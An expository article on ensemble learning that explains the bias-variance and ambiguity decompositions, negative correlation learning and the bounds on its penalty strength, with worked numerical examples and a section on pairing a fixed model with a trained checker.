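# Negative correlation learning and the ambiguity decomposition of ensemble error

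## Why should the models in an ensemble make different mistakes?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a set of models, called members, that perform the same task and whose outputs are combined into one, usually by averaging or voting. Ensembles often predict better than a single model of the same kind, but only if the members differ. *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* (Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo, 2005) notes that a million identical estimators are no better than one. Negative correlation learning trains neural networks to differ by adding to each network's training objective a reward for distance from the group's average output.

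### How a single model goes wrong

A model is a function f that takes an input x, such as the floor area and age of a house, and returns a prediction f(x), such as its price. The function contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values of them. Training requires examples, each of which pairs an input with the right answer (the target, t), and a loss, which is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. Most neural networks are trained by gradient descent. It calculates how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times.

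For numerical targets, the usual loss is the squared error, (f − t)², where f is the model's prediction and t is the target, so an error of 2 gives four times the loss of an error of 1. When the target is a class, such as "spam" or "not spam", the model normally returns a probability for every class, and the cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the true class. The loss is 0.105 if p is 0.9 and 2.303 if p is 0.1. The 0/1 loss is 1 for a wrong class and 0 for the right one, so its average over many inputs is the error rate. People often care about the error rate, but gradient descent can make little use of the 0/1 loss, because a tiny change in a parameter nearly always leaves the predicted class, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Practitioners therefore tend to train on cross-entropy and report the error rate.

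The goal of training is a low error on new examples, called the test error. The training examples are only a sample, and a flexible model can fit the sample's random quirks along with the underlying pattern. Such a model overfits, which means its training error is small but its test error is large. A model that is too rigid, or whose training stops too early, underfits, and both errors are large.

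Bias and variance make this precise. Brown, Wyatt and colleagues (2004), in *Diversity Creation Methods*, use the example of a network that has to approximate a sine wave from a limited set of noisy points. At the input 2 the right answer is about 0.909. One training run might give a network whose output there is 0.93. A second run, with a fresh sample of points or different random starting weights, might give 0.88. Over many imagined runs the outputs form a distribution, and for squared error the expected loss splits into two parts:

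E[(f − t)²] = (E[f] − t)² + E[(f − E[f])²]

E is the average over all those runs. The first term on the right is the bias, which many texts call the squared bias, and it measures how far the average output lies from the target. The second is the variance, which measures the scatter of the individual runs around their mean. If the networks in the sine example averaged 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the bias term would be about 0.0017 and the variance 0.0025, for an expected squared error of 0.0042. Noise in the targets adds a third term, which no model can remove.

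In *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023), Wood, Mu and colleagues illustrate bias and variance with a dartboard on which each dart is one training run. Darts clustered away from the bullseye show high bias, and widely scattered darts show high variance. Rigid models tend to have high bias, and flexible ones high variance. A similar decomposition holds for cross-entropy, but the 0/1 loss does not split in this simple additive form.

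### What averaging removes

An ensemble has M members, f₁ to f_M, and their average output is f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_M)/M. If all the members come from the same training procedure and differ only in their random draws, each has the same expected output, and so does the average. Averaging therefore leaves the bias unchanged, and any improvement comes from lower variance. For example, if networks of a certain type overshoot the sine wave by 0.04 on average, averaging a thousand of them won't reduce that overshoot.

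How much it cuts depends on the correlation between the members' errors, ρ. A correlation of 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. A lecture from Carnegie Mellon University begins with two members, each with variance σ². The variance of their sum is σ² + σ² + 2ρσ², and halving the sum divides this by four, which leaves σ²(1 + ρ)/2. With M members the sum contains M variances of σ² and M(M − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by M² gives the general formula:

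variance of f̄ = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M)

For ten members it yields the following.

| Correlation ρ | Variance of the average of ten | Independent models with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 σ² | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 σ² | about 1.8 |
| 1 | 1.00 σ² | 1 |

Ten copies of one model have ρ = 1 and perform no better than a single copy. Perhaps more surprisingly, the middle row shows that ten members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduce error less than two independent members would.

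Adding more members doesn't help much either. As M grows, the second term of the formula approaches zero but the first stays, so the variance never falls below ρσ². At ρ = 0.5, a thousand members bring it to 0.5005σ², little better than ten. *Diversification Across Predictors* (Li, 2026), a paper on forecasting stock returns, gives the reduction in variance from adding one member to M as σ²(1 − ρ)/(M(M + 1)). At ρ = 0.5, the second member reduces the variance by a quarter of σ², and the eleventh by less than half a percent of σ². Improving the ensemble further soon requires lowering the correlation.

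Random forests are the best-known case of this. A forest averages many decision trees, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Each split in a tree can also use only one of a few randomly selected input variables, so the trees cannot all rely on the same few. In the chapter *Random Forests* of their statistics textbook, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman put the typical correlation between such trees at 0.05 or lower, with a variance per tree not much above that of an ordinary tree. On a standard set of spam data, resampling alone gave an error rate of 5.4%, and resampling with the restricted splits gave 4.88%, a modest gain that they found statistically significant.

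According to the same chapter, ρ is easy to misread. It measures whether two members tend to overshoot in the same repetitions when the whole training is repeated many times and the input is held fixed. It is not the correlation between their outputs across a test set, which will be strong for any two good models because both follow the target.

Votes behave much like averages. In their survey, Brown and colleagues consider 21 classifiers that decide by majority vote, which fails only if at least 11 are wrong on the same input. If each classifier is wrong on 30% of inputs and the errors are independent, the vote is wrong on about 2.6% of inputs, compared with 30% if the classifiers are all copies. They add that full independence never holds in practice. The members must also be better than chance. In a two-way choice, if independent voters are each wrong more than half the time, adding more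 of them makes the vote less accurate.

### Implicit and explicit diversity

The survey by Brown and colleagues classifies methods for making members differ by whether they use information about diversity while building the ensemble. Implicit methods use none and rely on randomness or variety to produce different errors. The simplest gives each network different random starting weights. Bagging gives each member its own resample of the training data, drawn with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. A third option is to mix architectures, which can address errors that resampling cannot, since two straight-line models will both miss the same curve whatever data they train on. In a simulated regression problem, Li found that a mixture of linear models and two types of neural network had less correlated errors, and gained more from averaging, than ensembles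 of a single type.

In 2004 the survey called random starting weights the least effective source of diversity, because in several experiments networks with different starting weights ended up with very similar patterns of error. Random starts have since become common in deep learning, and Wood and colleagues cite the observation that they are often enough to make the errors of deep networks partly independent.

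Explicit methods deliberately train the members of an ensemble to make different mistakes. Boosting, for example, trains members one after another and gives each new one a version of the data that emphasises the examples earlier members got wrong. Negative correlation learning instead changes the loss, adding what Reeve and Brown (2018) describe in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* as a diversity penalty term. The ambiguity decomposition justifies this term by showing exactly how much disagreement among the members lowers the ensemble's squared error below their average squared error.

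Louppe (2014) shows in *Understanding Random Forests* that when members share a training set and differ only in independent random seeds, their correlation ρ equals the share of a member's variance that comes from the training set. This share cannot be negative, so random seeds can bring the correlation down towards 0 but no further. The variance formula allows ρ to fall as low as −1/(M − 1), which is −1/9 for ten members. At that value, the errors around the mean cancel completely and the variance of the average is zero. To make the correlation negative, the training of one member has to depend on what the others do.

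Making the members more different does not always improve the ensemble. Louppe points out that randomness strong enough to decorrelate the members usually also raises their bias, which averaging cannot reduce. Wood and colleagues object on similar grounds to the many papers that try to maximise diversity. They regard diversity as one quantity to balance against bias and variance.

### One fixed model and one checker

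So far, we have assumed that every member of the ensemble can be trained, but often one cannot. A company may have paid heavily to train a model and be unwilling to change it, or it may rent access to a model whose parameters only the supplier can change. We call this already trained model, whose parameters no longer change, the fixed model. The company can still train a second model, the checker, and use its output to accept or reject what the fixed model produces.

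Engineers of reliable software have long used arrangements similar to ensembles. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, call an architecture asymmetric if a primary part does the computation and a secondary part detects errors and handles the recovery. An ensemble is closer to their symmetric case, such as N-version programming, where several independently written programs do the same job. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, find clear evidence that these diverse versions are more reliable than a single one, but no agreement about how much more. Popov and Strigini argue that the same difficulties arise in assessing a plain checker, in a somewhat subtler form.

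Every input to such a pair has one of four outcomes.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model is right | correct output goes through | false rejection |
| Fixed model is wrong | joint failure | caught error |

A joint failure is an input on which the fixed model is wrong and the checker misses the error. A false rejection is a correct output of the fixed model that the checker rejects. Both are undesirable, and a checker can trivially avoid joint failures by rejecting everything, or false rejections by accepting everything, but either strategy maximizes the other kind of error.

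Correlation also matters when a checker screens a fixed model's outputs. Suppose the task is a yes-or-no question, the fixed model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 inputs, and the checker answers the same question and rejects any output that differs from its own answer. If the checker is a copy of the fixed model, the two never differ, so it catches none of the 100 errors. If the checker is instead a model that is wrong on 100 inputs independently of the fixed model, both will be wrong on about 10 inputs. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question agree, so those 10 errors get through, and the checker catches the other 90. It also rejects about 90 correct outputs, where it alone was wrong. The checker is 90% accurate in both cases, so the difference comes only from how much its errors overlap with the fixed model's.

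The pair partly resembles an ensemble. However, nobody averages the two outputs, so the variance formula does not apply directly, and only one of the two models can change in response to the other.

Two questions remain about the penalty in negative correlation learning. Training that pushes a member away from its group's average may also push it away from the target, and it is not obvious how much accuracy each member loses or when the ensemble makes up for the loss. It is also unclear whether the penalty carries over to the pair, where only the checker can change and its users count joint failures and false rejections instead of the squared error of an average.

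## How does the ambiguity decomposition split an ensemble's error?

In *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995), Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity that later authors call the ambiguity decomposition. It states that an ensemble's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus a measure of how much the members disagree, which Krogh and Vedelsby named the ambiguity.

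### The identity and its proof

Each member i has a nonnegative weight w_i, and the weights sum to one. The ensemble's output is the weighted average f̄ = w₁f₁ + … + w_M f_M. Equal weights of 1/M give the plain average from the previous section.

Krogh and Vedelsby skip most of the algebra, but Brown and colleagues supply it in their survey. The first step is to add and subtract f̄ inside one member's error:

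f_i − t = (f_i − f̄) + (f̄ − t)

Squaring both sides gives three terms:

(f_i − t)² = (f_i − f̄)² + (f̄ − t)² + 2(f_i − f̄)(f̄ − t)

Now multiply by w_i and add up over all members. The term (f̄ − t)² is the same for every member and the weights sum to one, so it comes through unchanged. The last term becomes 2(f̄ − t) × Σ w_i(f_i − f̄). That sum is Σ w_i f_i minus f̄, which is f̄ − f̄ = 0, so the last term disappears. Rearranging what remains gives the identity:

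(f̄ − t)² = Σ w_i(f_i − t)² − Σ w_i(f_i − f̄)²

ensemble error = average member error − ambiguity

For example, suppose three equally weighted members return 8, 11 and 14, and the target is 10. Their average is 11.

| Member | Output | Squared error | Squared distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 9 |
| Average | 11 | 7 | 6 |

The ensemble's error is (11 − 10)² = 1, which equals the average member error of 7 minus the ambiguity of 6. The decomposition also holds for unequal weights. If the first member has a weight of one half and the other two have a quarter each, the output is 10.25, the weighted average member error is 6.25 and the ambiguity is 6.1875, so the ensemble's error is 6.25 − 6.1875 = 0.0625.

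*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), a critique of mathematical arguments for the value of diverse groups, likens the identity to Pythagoras's theorem. The three outputs can be plotted as a single point, (8, 11, 14). The nearest point with three equal coordinates is (11, 11, 11). The target, (10, 10, 10), also has equal coordinates, so the three points form a right-angled triangle. The squared distance from the outputs to the target is 21, and the squares of the two shorter sides are 18 and 3. Dividing by three gives 7 = 6 + 1.

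With two equally weighted members, the ambiguity is a quarter of the squared difference between their outputs. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) uses this to prove that separately trained models must roughly agree if averaging them would barely lower their error. Averaging helps little, for instance, when both models are close to the lowest error that their family of functions allows and their average belongs to the same family. The argument doesn't require anyone to build the average, and the two models can agree without being accurate.

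### The average member and the best member

If none of the weights are negative, the ambiguity is never negative, so the ensemble's error never exceeds the average error of its members. It can still exceed the error of its best member. If the target in the example were 8, the members' errors would be 0, 9 and 36, and the ensemble's error would be 9.

Brown and colleagues reply that nobody knows in advance which member will be best on a given input. The realistic alternative to averaging is therefore to pick a member at random, and the average's squared error is no higher than the expected squared error of a random pick. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) objects that this guarantee does not mean that the average beats most of the members, or that it is always preferable to a randomly chosen one.

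An ensemble can have a lower squared error than a randomly picked member has on average, even when most members are more accurate than the ensemble. Suppose that the target is 10, four members return exactly 10 and a fifth returns 20. The average is 12, with a squared error of 4, so four of the five members beat the ensemble. A random pick therefore also beats it four times out of five, but the fifth member's squared error of 100 brings the pick's expected error to 20. Averaging does better here because squaring gives more weight to one large mistake than to many small ones. If the measure were how often the answer was exactly right, the random pick would do better.

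### Measuring disagreement without labels

The ambiguity depends on the members' outputs and their weights but not on the target. In the example it is 6 whether the target is 10 or 8. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that it can therefore be estimated from unlabelled data, meaning inputs without known targets. Such inputs are often much easier to obtain than labels, so the estimate can draw on many of them and be very precise. Subtracting the estimated ambiguity from an estimate of the members' average error gives an estimate of the ensemble's error.

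They also use unlabelled data to choose the weights. At the best weights, a network's error minus its average squared distance from the ensemble is the same for every network with a positive weight. An inaccurate network can therefore have a positive weight if it disagrees enough with the others. A network that is too inaccurate, or too similar to the rest, should have a weight of zero. In the follow-up *Learning with Ensembles* (1996), Sollich and Krogh note that choosing the weights to minimise the estimated error makes that estimate biased.

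Since the ensemble's squared error cannot be negative, the ambiguity is a lower bound on the members' average squared error. If the members output 8, 11 and 14, their average squared error is at least 6, whatever the target is. But low ambiguity does not imply low error. If the target is 10, adding 100 to all three outputs leaves the ambiguity at 6 but raises the ensemble's squared error from 1 to 10,201.

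*Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), a paper on predicting river flow, describes this blind spot for networks that differ only in their random starting weights and the order of their training data. Each network's error is the sum of a part that all the networks share and a part specific to its random seed. The shared part cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so it doesn't affect the spread of the outputs.

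### The 1995 experiments

Krogh and Vedelsby tested whether deliberately raising the ambiguity would improve an ensemble. They withheld a different set of K training examples from each network. This left each network with less data, which should increase its error, but it also made the networks' training sets differ more. They conjectured that, for a good choice of K and ensemble size, the ambiguity would rise more than the average member error would.

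The task was to approximate a square wave, a function of one variable that jumps between two levels. Each ensemble had five networks, each with one hidden layer of 20 units, and there were 200 random training examples. At K = 40, each network trained on 160 examples, and the sets of 40 left out did not have to overlap. Krogh and Vedelsby measured the error and the ambiguity on 1,000 random inputs and averaged the results over 12 runs.

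The ensemble's error was the same at K = 40 as at K = 0, even though at K = 40 every network had lost a fifth of its data. They considered this weak support for the conjecture. But they had run many other experiments, in which withholding examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt, and they admit that, depending on the setup, "the curve can take on almost any form".

They also kept only ensembles in which at least four of the five networks converged. When they withheld no examples (K = 0), none of the networks converged in about half of the runs, which seldom happened when they withheld some. Including every run would have made K = 0 look much worse, but most of the difference would have come from failed training, so the comparison would have been of little use for studying ambiguity. They concluded that it was still unclear when withholding data lowers the error.

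Other results were more favourable. The ensemble error estimated from the withheld examples and the ambiguity was close to the true error, and optimising the weights reduced the error further.

In their last experiment, Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity for active learning, in which the learner selects the inputs to be labeled with targets. An ensemble of five networks began with a single example of the square wave, over a narrower range of inputs. At each step, they drew 800 random inputs and added the one with the largest ambiguity, along with its target, to the training set. For comparison, they gave other ensembles randomly chosen inputs. They ran 40 tests of each kind for every training set size, up to about 50 examples. Active learning gave significantly lower error, and its results varied less from test to test.

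The lower bound explains why this can work. An input with high ambiguity must have a high average member error, so its target is likely to be informative. The method cannot find inputs on which all the networks make the same mistake. The test was also easy, with a single input variable and no noise in the targets.

### Variance and covariance

The ambiguity decomposition concerns one set of trained members. To predict how well a training procedure will do in general, we need an average over many training runs, as in the bias–variance decomposition. Ueda and Nakano (1996), in *Generalization error of ensemble estimators*, derived the version for ensembles. With equal weights and noise-free targets, it is

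E[(f̄ − t)²] = b̄² + var/M + (1 − 1/M) covar

Here b̄ is the average over the members of E[f_i] − t, the gap between a member's mean output and the target. The term var is the members' average variance, and covar is the average covariance over all pairs of different members. The covariance of a pair is positive if the two members tend to be high or low in the same runs.

If every member has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, then covar is ρσ², and the last two terms reduce to the formula σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/M) from the previous section. The general version also allows members of different types. If the target is 10, two members whose mean outputs are 9 and 11 have biases of −1 and +1, so b̄ is zero. Wood and colleagues call the resulting reduction in bias the disparity, which is zero when all members have the same mean output.

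Meir had already split the ensemble's variance into a variance term and a covariance term in *Bias, Variance and the Combination of Least Squares Estimators*. Brown and colleagues point out that an equivalent decomposition appeared much earlier, in Harry Markowitz's 1952 paper on choosing investments.

### Why ambiguity cannot rise alone

In *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, Brown and colleagues show how the two decompositions fit together. The link is a quantity Ω, which is the members' average squared distance from the ensemble's mean output E[f̄]:

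Ω = (1/M) Σ E[(f_i − E[f̄])²] = var + (1/M) Σ (E[f_i] − E[f̄])²

The right-hand side has two parts: the scatter of each member around its own mean, and the spread of those means around the ensemble's mean. If all members have the same mean output, as in an ensemble of identical networks with different random seeds, the second part is zero and Ω equals var. The survey by Brown and colleagues gives only this special case.

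Ω appears in both terms of the ambiguity decomposition once we average over training runs:

E[average member error] = b̄² + Ω

E[ambiguity] = Ω − var(f̄)

var(f̄) is the variance of the ensemble's output, equal to var/M + (1 − 1/M) covar. The first line comes from adding and subtracting E[f̄] inside each member's error. The second line is the ambiguity decomposition with E[f̄] in place of the target t, since the identity holds for any target. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels Ω and leaves b̄² + var(f̄), which is Ueda and Nakano's result.

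Suppose a change to the training raises the expected ambiguity by 1. By the second line, Ω has risen, var(f̄) has fallen, or both have changed. If Ω rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the average member error also rises by 1 and the ensemble's error stays the same. If instead var(f̄) falls by 1 and nothing else changes, the ensemble's error falls by 1.

The table below gives an example with ten members, all with the same mean output and a b̄² of 1.

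| | Ω | Correlation | Variance of ensemble | Ambiguity | Average member error | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 5 | 3.2 |
| Members vary more | 8 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 9 | 5.4 |
| Members correlate less | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 5 | 1.4 |

Both changes double the ambiguity, but the first makes the ensemble much worse and the second makes it much better, so the ambiguity alone is not enough to tell them apart.

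The second line also implies that the expected ambiguity cannot exceed Ω, because var(f̄) cannot be negative. As Wood and colleagues note, if the members have the same mean output, the expected ambiguity therefore cannot exceed their average variance.

Wood and colleagues measured these quantities for bagged decision trees on Californian house price data. When they added more trees of a fixed depth, the average bias and variance of the trees stayed constant while the ambiguity grew, so the ambiguity accounted for the entire improvement. When they kept ten trees and varied their depth, all three quantities changed. It is therefore safe to credit an improvement to ambiguity when adding trees, because the individual trees are no different from before, but not when changing their depth.

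### Disagreement as a goal

According to Wood and colleagues, many authors wrongly cite the ambiguity decomposition as the reason all ensembles work. The decomposition applies only to squared error, and other losses need their own decompositions. It also requires the ensemble to average its members' outputs. An ensemble that takes the median instead can do worse than its average member. If the target is 10 and the outputs are 10, 13 and 13, the median's squared error is 9, while the members' average squared error is 6.

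A second misreading is common even where the identity applies. Researchers who study crowds call the identity the diversity prediction theorem, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that some people take it as proof that more diversity lowers a group's error. That would follow only if the average member error stayed the same. These three sets of outputs, all with a target of 10, show how that average can change.

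| Outputs | Average member error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 10, 11 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 8, 11, 14 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 5, 11, 20 | 42 | 38 | 4 |

Here the ensemble with the most disagreement has the largest error. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* argues more generally that the identity reveals little about the effect of diversity unless one controls for the members' ability, because a group's average member error must be at least as high as its diversity.

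When Krogh and Vedelsby derive their result, they write that more ambiguity improves the ensemble if the individual errors do not increase. In their conclusion, though, they say it is important for the members to disagree as much as possible, which the identity does not support. *LoMETab* (2026), which builds ensembles of neural networks for tabular data, states more carefully that the ensemble's error falls only when the ambiguity rises by more than the average member error does.

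It is also hard to credit one member with a share of the ambiguity. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) ranks AI forecasters of yes-or-no events by how much worse the best possible team becomes when each model is excluded, and treats this ranking as a practical counterpart of each model's contribution to diversity. But removing a model changes the average member error as well as the ambiguity, so a model can rank highly just because it is accurate.

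The identity holds for any given set of outputs, but training changes the outputs, and so changes both the average error and the ambiguity. The algebra doesn't determine which will change more. In the experiment with withheld examples, Krogh and Vedelsby made the networks' training sets more different and found that the ensemble could get better, get worse or stay the same. Negative correlation learning acts on the outputs directly by including the ambiguity in the training objective, so it needs a weight that sets how much disagreement counts relative to accuracy.

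## How does negative correlation learning push members apart?

Negative correlation learning trains each member on its own squared error plus a penalty term that becomes more negative as the member's output moves away from the ensemble's average. Yong Liu and Xin Yao proposed the method in 1997, and Liu's 1998 thesis sets out the mathematics. Bruce Rosen had used a similar penalty in 1996 but trained the networks one after another, whereas Liu and Yao trained them all at once.

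### The loss and the update

The loss of member i is

e_i = ½(f_i − t)² + λp_i, where p_i = (f_i − f̄) × Σ_{j≠i} (f_j − f̄)

The factor of ½ only simplifies the derivatives, and λ is the penalty strength. The penalty p_i is member i's deviation from the average multiplied by the sum of the other members' deviations. Because deviations from an average sum to zero, the others' deviations sum to −(f_i − f̄), so the penalty equals −(f_i − f̄)². It is zero when the member agrees with the average and negative otherwise.

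Gradient descent needs the rate at which this loss changes as f_i rises. Liu and Yao used

(f_i − t) − λ(f_i − f̄)

The first part pulls the member towards the target and the second pushes it away from the average. Brown and colleagues give the full algorithm in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*:

1. Take one training example, compute the output of every member, and average the outputs to get f̄.
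2. For each member, compute (f_i − t) − λ(f_i − f̄).
3. Multiply this by the rate at which the member's output changes with each of its weights, and move each weight a small step in the opposite direction.
4. Go on to the next example, and repeat the whole pass over the data as often as desired.

The penalty adds little computation, because the only thing the members exchange is f̄.

In the previous section's example, the target was 10 and the three members' outputs were 8, 11 and 14, with an average of 11. These are the members' gradients at three penalty strengths.

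| Member | Output | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

A negative gradient raises the output and a positive one lowers it. At λ = 0, each member moves towards the target. At λ = 1, all three have the same gradient, because f_i cancels and leaves f̄ − t, the ensemble's error. The average is 1 too high, so every member moves down, including the first, which is already too low.

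Suppose that training could move the outputs directly, by 0.1 times the gradient. One update would then give the following.

| λ | New outputs | New average | New ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.2, 10.9, 13.6 | 10.9 | 4.86 |
| 0.5 | 8.05, 10.9, 13.75 | 10.9 | 5.415 |
| 1 | 7.9, 10.9, 13.9 | 10.9 | 6 |

The average moves to 10.9 in every case. The penalty's contributions to the three gradients cancel, so the penalty affects only the spread around the average. Each update multiplies a member's deviation from the average by 1 − 0.1(1 − λ), which is 0.9 at λ = 0, 0.95 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. The phrase "pushes members apart" is therefore a little misleading. On a single example, members come together more slowly when λ is between 0 and 1, and they separate only if λ exceeds 1.

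Brown and colleagues work through a similar case with five members, in which one member returns 8, the target is 4 and the ensemble's average is 3. That member's gradient is 4 − 5λ, so its output moves down towards the target if λ is below 0.8 and up away from it if λ is above 0.8. They point out that the downward move would take the average further from the target. That is true if only this member is updated, but the five gradients sum to −5 whatever λ is, so the average would rise towards the target if all five outputs moved freely.

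A real network can't adjust its output on each example independently, because changing one weight alters the output on many examples at once. Some members' outputs are also more sensitive to their weights than others'. Members can therefore stay different at λ = 1, where they all receive the same gradient for their outputs but each turns it into different weight changes. The penalty needs some initial difference to act on. Two networks with the same architecture, starting weights and sequence of examples will remain identical at any λ, since their gradients are equal at every step.

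Another way to see the effect is to rewrite the penalty as a change of target. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, show that for squared error and λ between 0 and 1, training with the penalty is equivalent to training each member independently on a target adjusted for the ensemble's error. Rearranging the gradient gives

(f_i − t) − λ(f_i − f̄) = (1 − λ)(f_i − t′), where t′ = t − (f̄ − t) × λ/(1 − λ)

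In the example, the ensemble's output is 1 too high, so at λ = 0.5 the adjusted target t′ is 9 instead of 10. At λ = 0.9, t′ is 1, and at λ = 0.99 it is −89. A stronger penalty makes each member correct more strongly for the ensemble's error, and near λ = 1 the adjusted target can lie very far from the real one.

### An assumption that turned out not to matter

Liu and Yao derived their gradient by assuming that f̄ doesn't depend on f_i. This is wrong, because each member contributes to the average. If the first member's output rises from 8 to 9, the average of the three rises from 11 to 11⅓.

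Holding f̄ constant also makes the derivative depend on how the penalty is written. The derivative of (f_i − f̄) × Σ_{j≠i}(f_j − f̄) with respect to f_i is then −(f_i − f̄), but the same penalty written as −(f_i − f̄)² has the derivative −2(f_i − f̄). If f̄ may vary with f_i, both forms give the correct derivative, −2(1 − 1/M)(f_i − f̄).

Brown and Wyatt (2003) dropped the assumption in *The Use of the Ambiguity Decomposition in Neural Network Ensemble Learning Methods* and found that the method exploits the ambiguity decomposition. They also identified other papers from the preceding decade that exploited it.

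Brown and colleagues later gave the argument in detail. They start from the ambiguity decomposition and put a weight on its second term, which gives a single loss for the whole ensemble:

average member error − λ × ambiguity

We will call this the shared loss. Since the ambiguity equals the average member error minus the ensemble error, it can also be written as

(1 − λ) × average member error + λ × ensemble error

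In the example, the members' average loss is 7 at λ = 0, 4 at λ = 0.5 and 1 at λ = 1. At λ = 0 it equals the average error of the members, and at λ = 1 it equals the error of the ensemble, so raising λ from 0 to 1 shifts training smoothly from independent to joint.

To find how the shared loss changes with f_i, we have to account for the change in the average f̄, which rises by 1/M as much as f_i. This shift changes the ambiguity through member i's distance from the average, which contributes a term proportional to (f_i − f̄)/M, and through the other members' distances, which contribute Σ_{j≠i}(f_j − f̄)/M. For the member at 8, these terms are −1 and +1. They always cancel because deviations from an average sum to zero.

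Treating the average as constant doesn't change the gradient of the shared loss, because the two terms it leaves out cancel. That gradient equals Liu and Yao's up to a constant factor, which the step size can absorb. Their algorithm therefore performs ordinary gradient descent on the shared loss, even though their derivation was faulty.

### Two scales for the penalty strength

Brown and colleagues write γ for the strength when they differentiate a member's own loss correctly. The gradient is then (f_i − t) − 2γ(1 − 1/M)(f_i − f̄). This has the same form as before, so the two strengths are related by

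λ = 2γ(1 − 1/M)

With two members, λ and γ are equal, while in a large ensemble λ is almost twice γ. The two are easy to confuse when comparing experiments. With ten members, a γ of 0.5 means λ = 0.9, which is close to joint training, even though 0.5 sounds like a moderate penalty.

With the factor of ½ on the squared error, setting γ = 0.5 makes the members' losses add up to M times the ensemble's error. This still doesn't quite train the ensemble as a single model, because the gradient of each member's loss leaves out that member's effect on the other members' penalties through f̄. The result is λ = 1 − 1/M, or two thirds for an ensemble of three. Joint training requires γ = M/(2(M − 1)), which is 0.75 for three members.

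### Brown's limit on the penalty strength

Liu and Yao observed that a positive λ could lower the covariance between members, but that too high a value rapidly increased their variance and raised the overall error. They recommended a λ between 0 and 1 to keep both weights in the shared loss, 1 − λ and λ, nonnegative. Brown and colleagues considered this justification questionable and looked for a limit on λ in the curvature of the loss.

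The analysis covers members of the form f_i = Σ w_k φ_k, a weighted sum of functions of the input. Many regression networks have this form, with φ_k as the output of a hidden unit and w_k as its weight in the final layer. The curvature of the loss along one weight is its second derivative with respect to that weight. At a proper minimum, the loss must curve upwards in every direction. If it curves downwards along any one weight, changing that weight can lower the loss.

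The derivation has two steps. Start with the gradient (f_i − t) − λ(f_i − f̄), and let f_i rise by 1. The first part rises by 1. The average rises by 1/M, so f_i − f̄ rises by 1 − 1/M, and the gradient as a whole rises by 1 − λ(1 − 1/M). Next, changing the weight w_k by a small amount changes f_i by φ_k times that amount, which brings in a factor of φ_k twice:

curvature along w_k = [1 − λ(1 − 1/M)] φ_k²

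As long as φ_k isn't zero, its square is positive, so the sign depends only on the bracket. The bracket is positive if and only if

λ < M/(M − 1)

This limit does not depend on the data, the size of the networks or the values of their weights. The table gives the limit on both scales, along with the γ that corresponds to λ = 1.

| Members | Brown's limit on λ | Brown's limit on γ | γ at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
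| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.781 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 0.617 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 1.07 | 0.569 | 0.533 |

The condition is necessary for a minimum but not sufficient. It covers only the curvatures along single weights, which are the diagonal entries of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives for all pairs of weights. A surface can curve upwards along each axis and still curve downwards in a direction between them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this and say that a tighter limit might exist.

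### Why the limit is really 1

Jeffares and colleagues prove the tighter limit by showing that if λ is greater than 1, the shared loss has no lower bound, so training can reduce it forever without reaching a minimum. Their theorem covers any continuous loss that can become arbitrarily large, including the squared error. They credit an earlier proof for one kind of classifier ensemble. Reeve and Brown cite a 2015 result that the weights diverge whenever λ exceeds 1.

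The two limits only seem to conflict. Brown's derivation doesn't allow every λ up to 2 for an ensemble of two, though it appears to. The reason can be seen when both members return the target, 10, and λ is 1.5.

If one member moves to 10 + s and the other stays at 10, the average member error becomes s²/2 and the ambiguity s²/4. The shared loss is then s²/2 − 1.5 × s²/4 = 0.125s², which rises with s and so discourages the move. If instead one member moves to 10 + s and the other to 10 − s, their average stays at 10 and the ensemble's error is zero. The average member error and the ambiguity are both s², so the shared loss is s² − 1.5s² = −0.5s², which falls as s grows.

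| s | Shared loss if one member moves | Shared loss if both move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | −0.5 |
| 10 | 12.5 | −50 |
| 100 | 1,250 | −5,000 |

Brown's calculation changes one weight and keeps everything else fixed. Along that direction, the loss curves upwards for any λ below 2. But gradient descent updates both members, and when they separate symmetrically, the shared loss is (1 − λ)s², which has no minimum for any λ above 1. Two members of a larger ensemble can separate in the same way while the rest stay on the target, so the limit of 1 doesn't depend on M.

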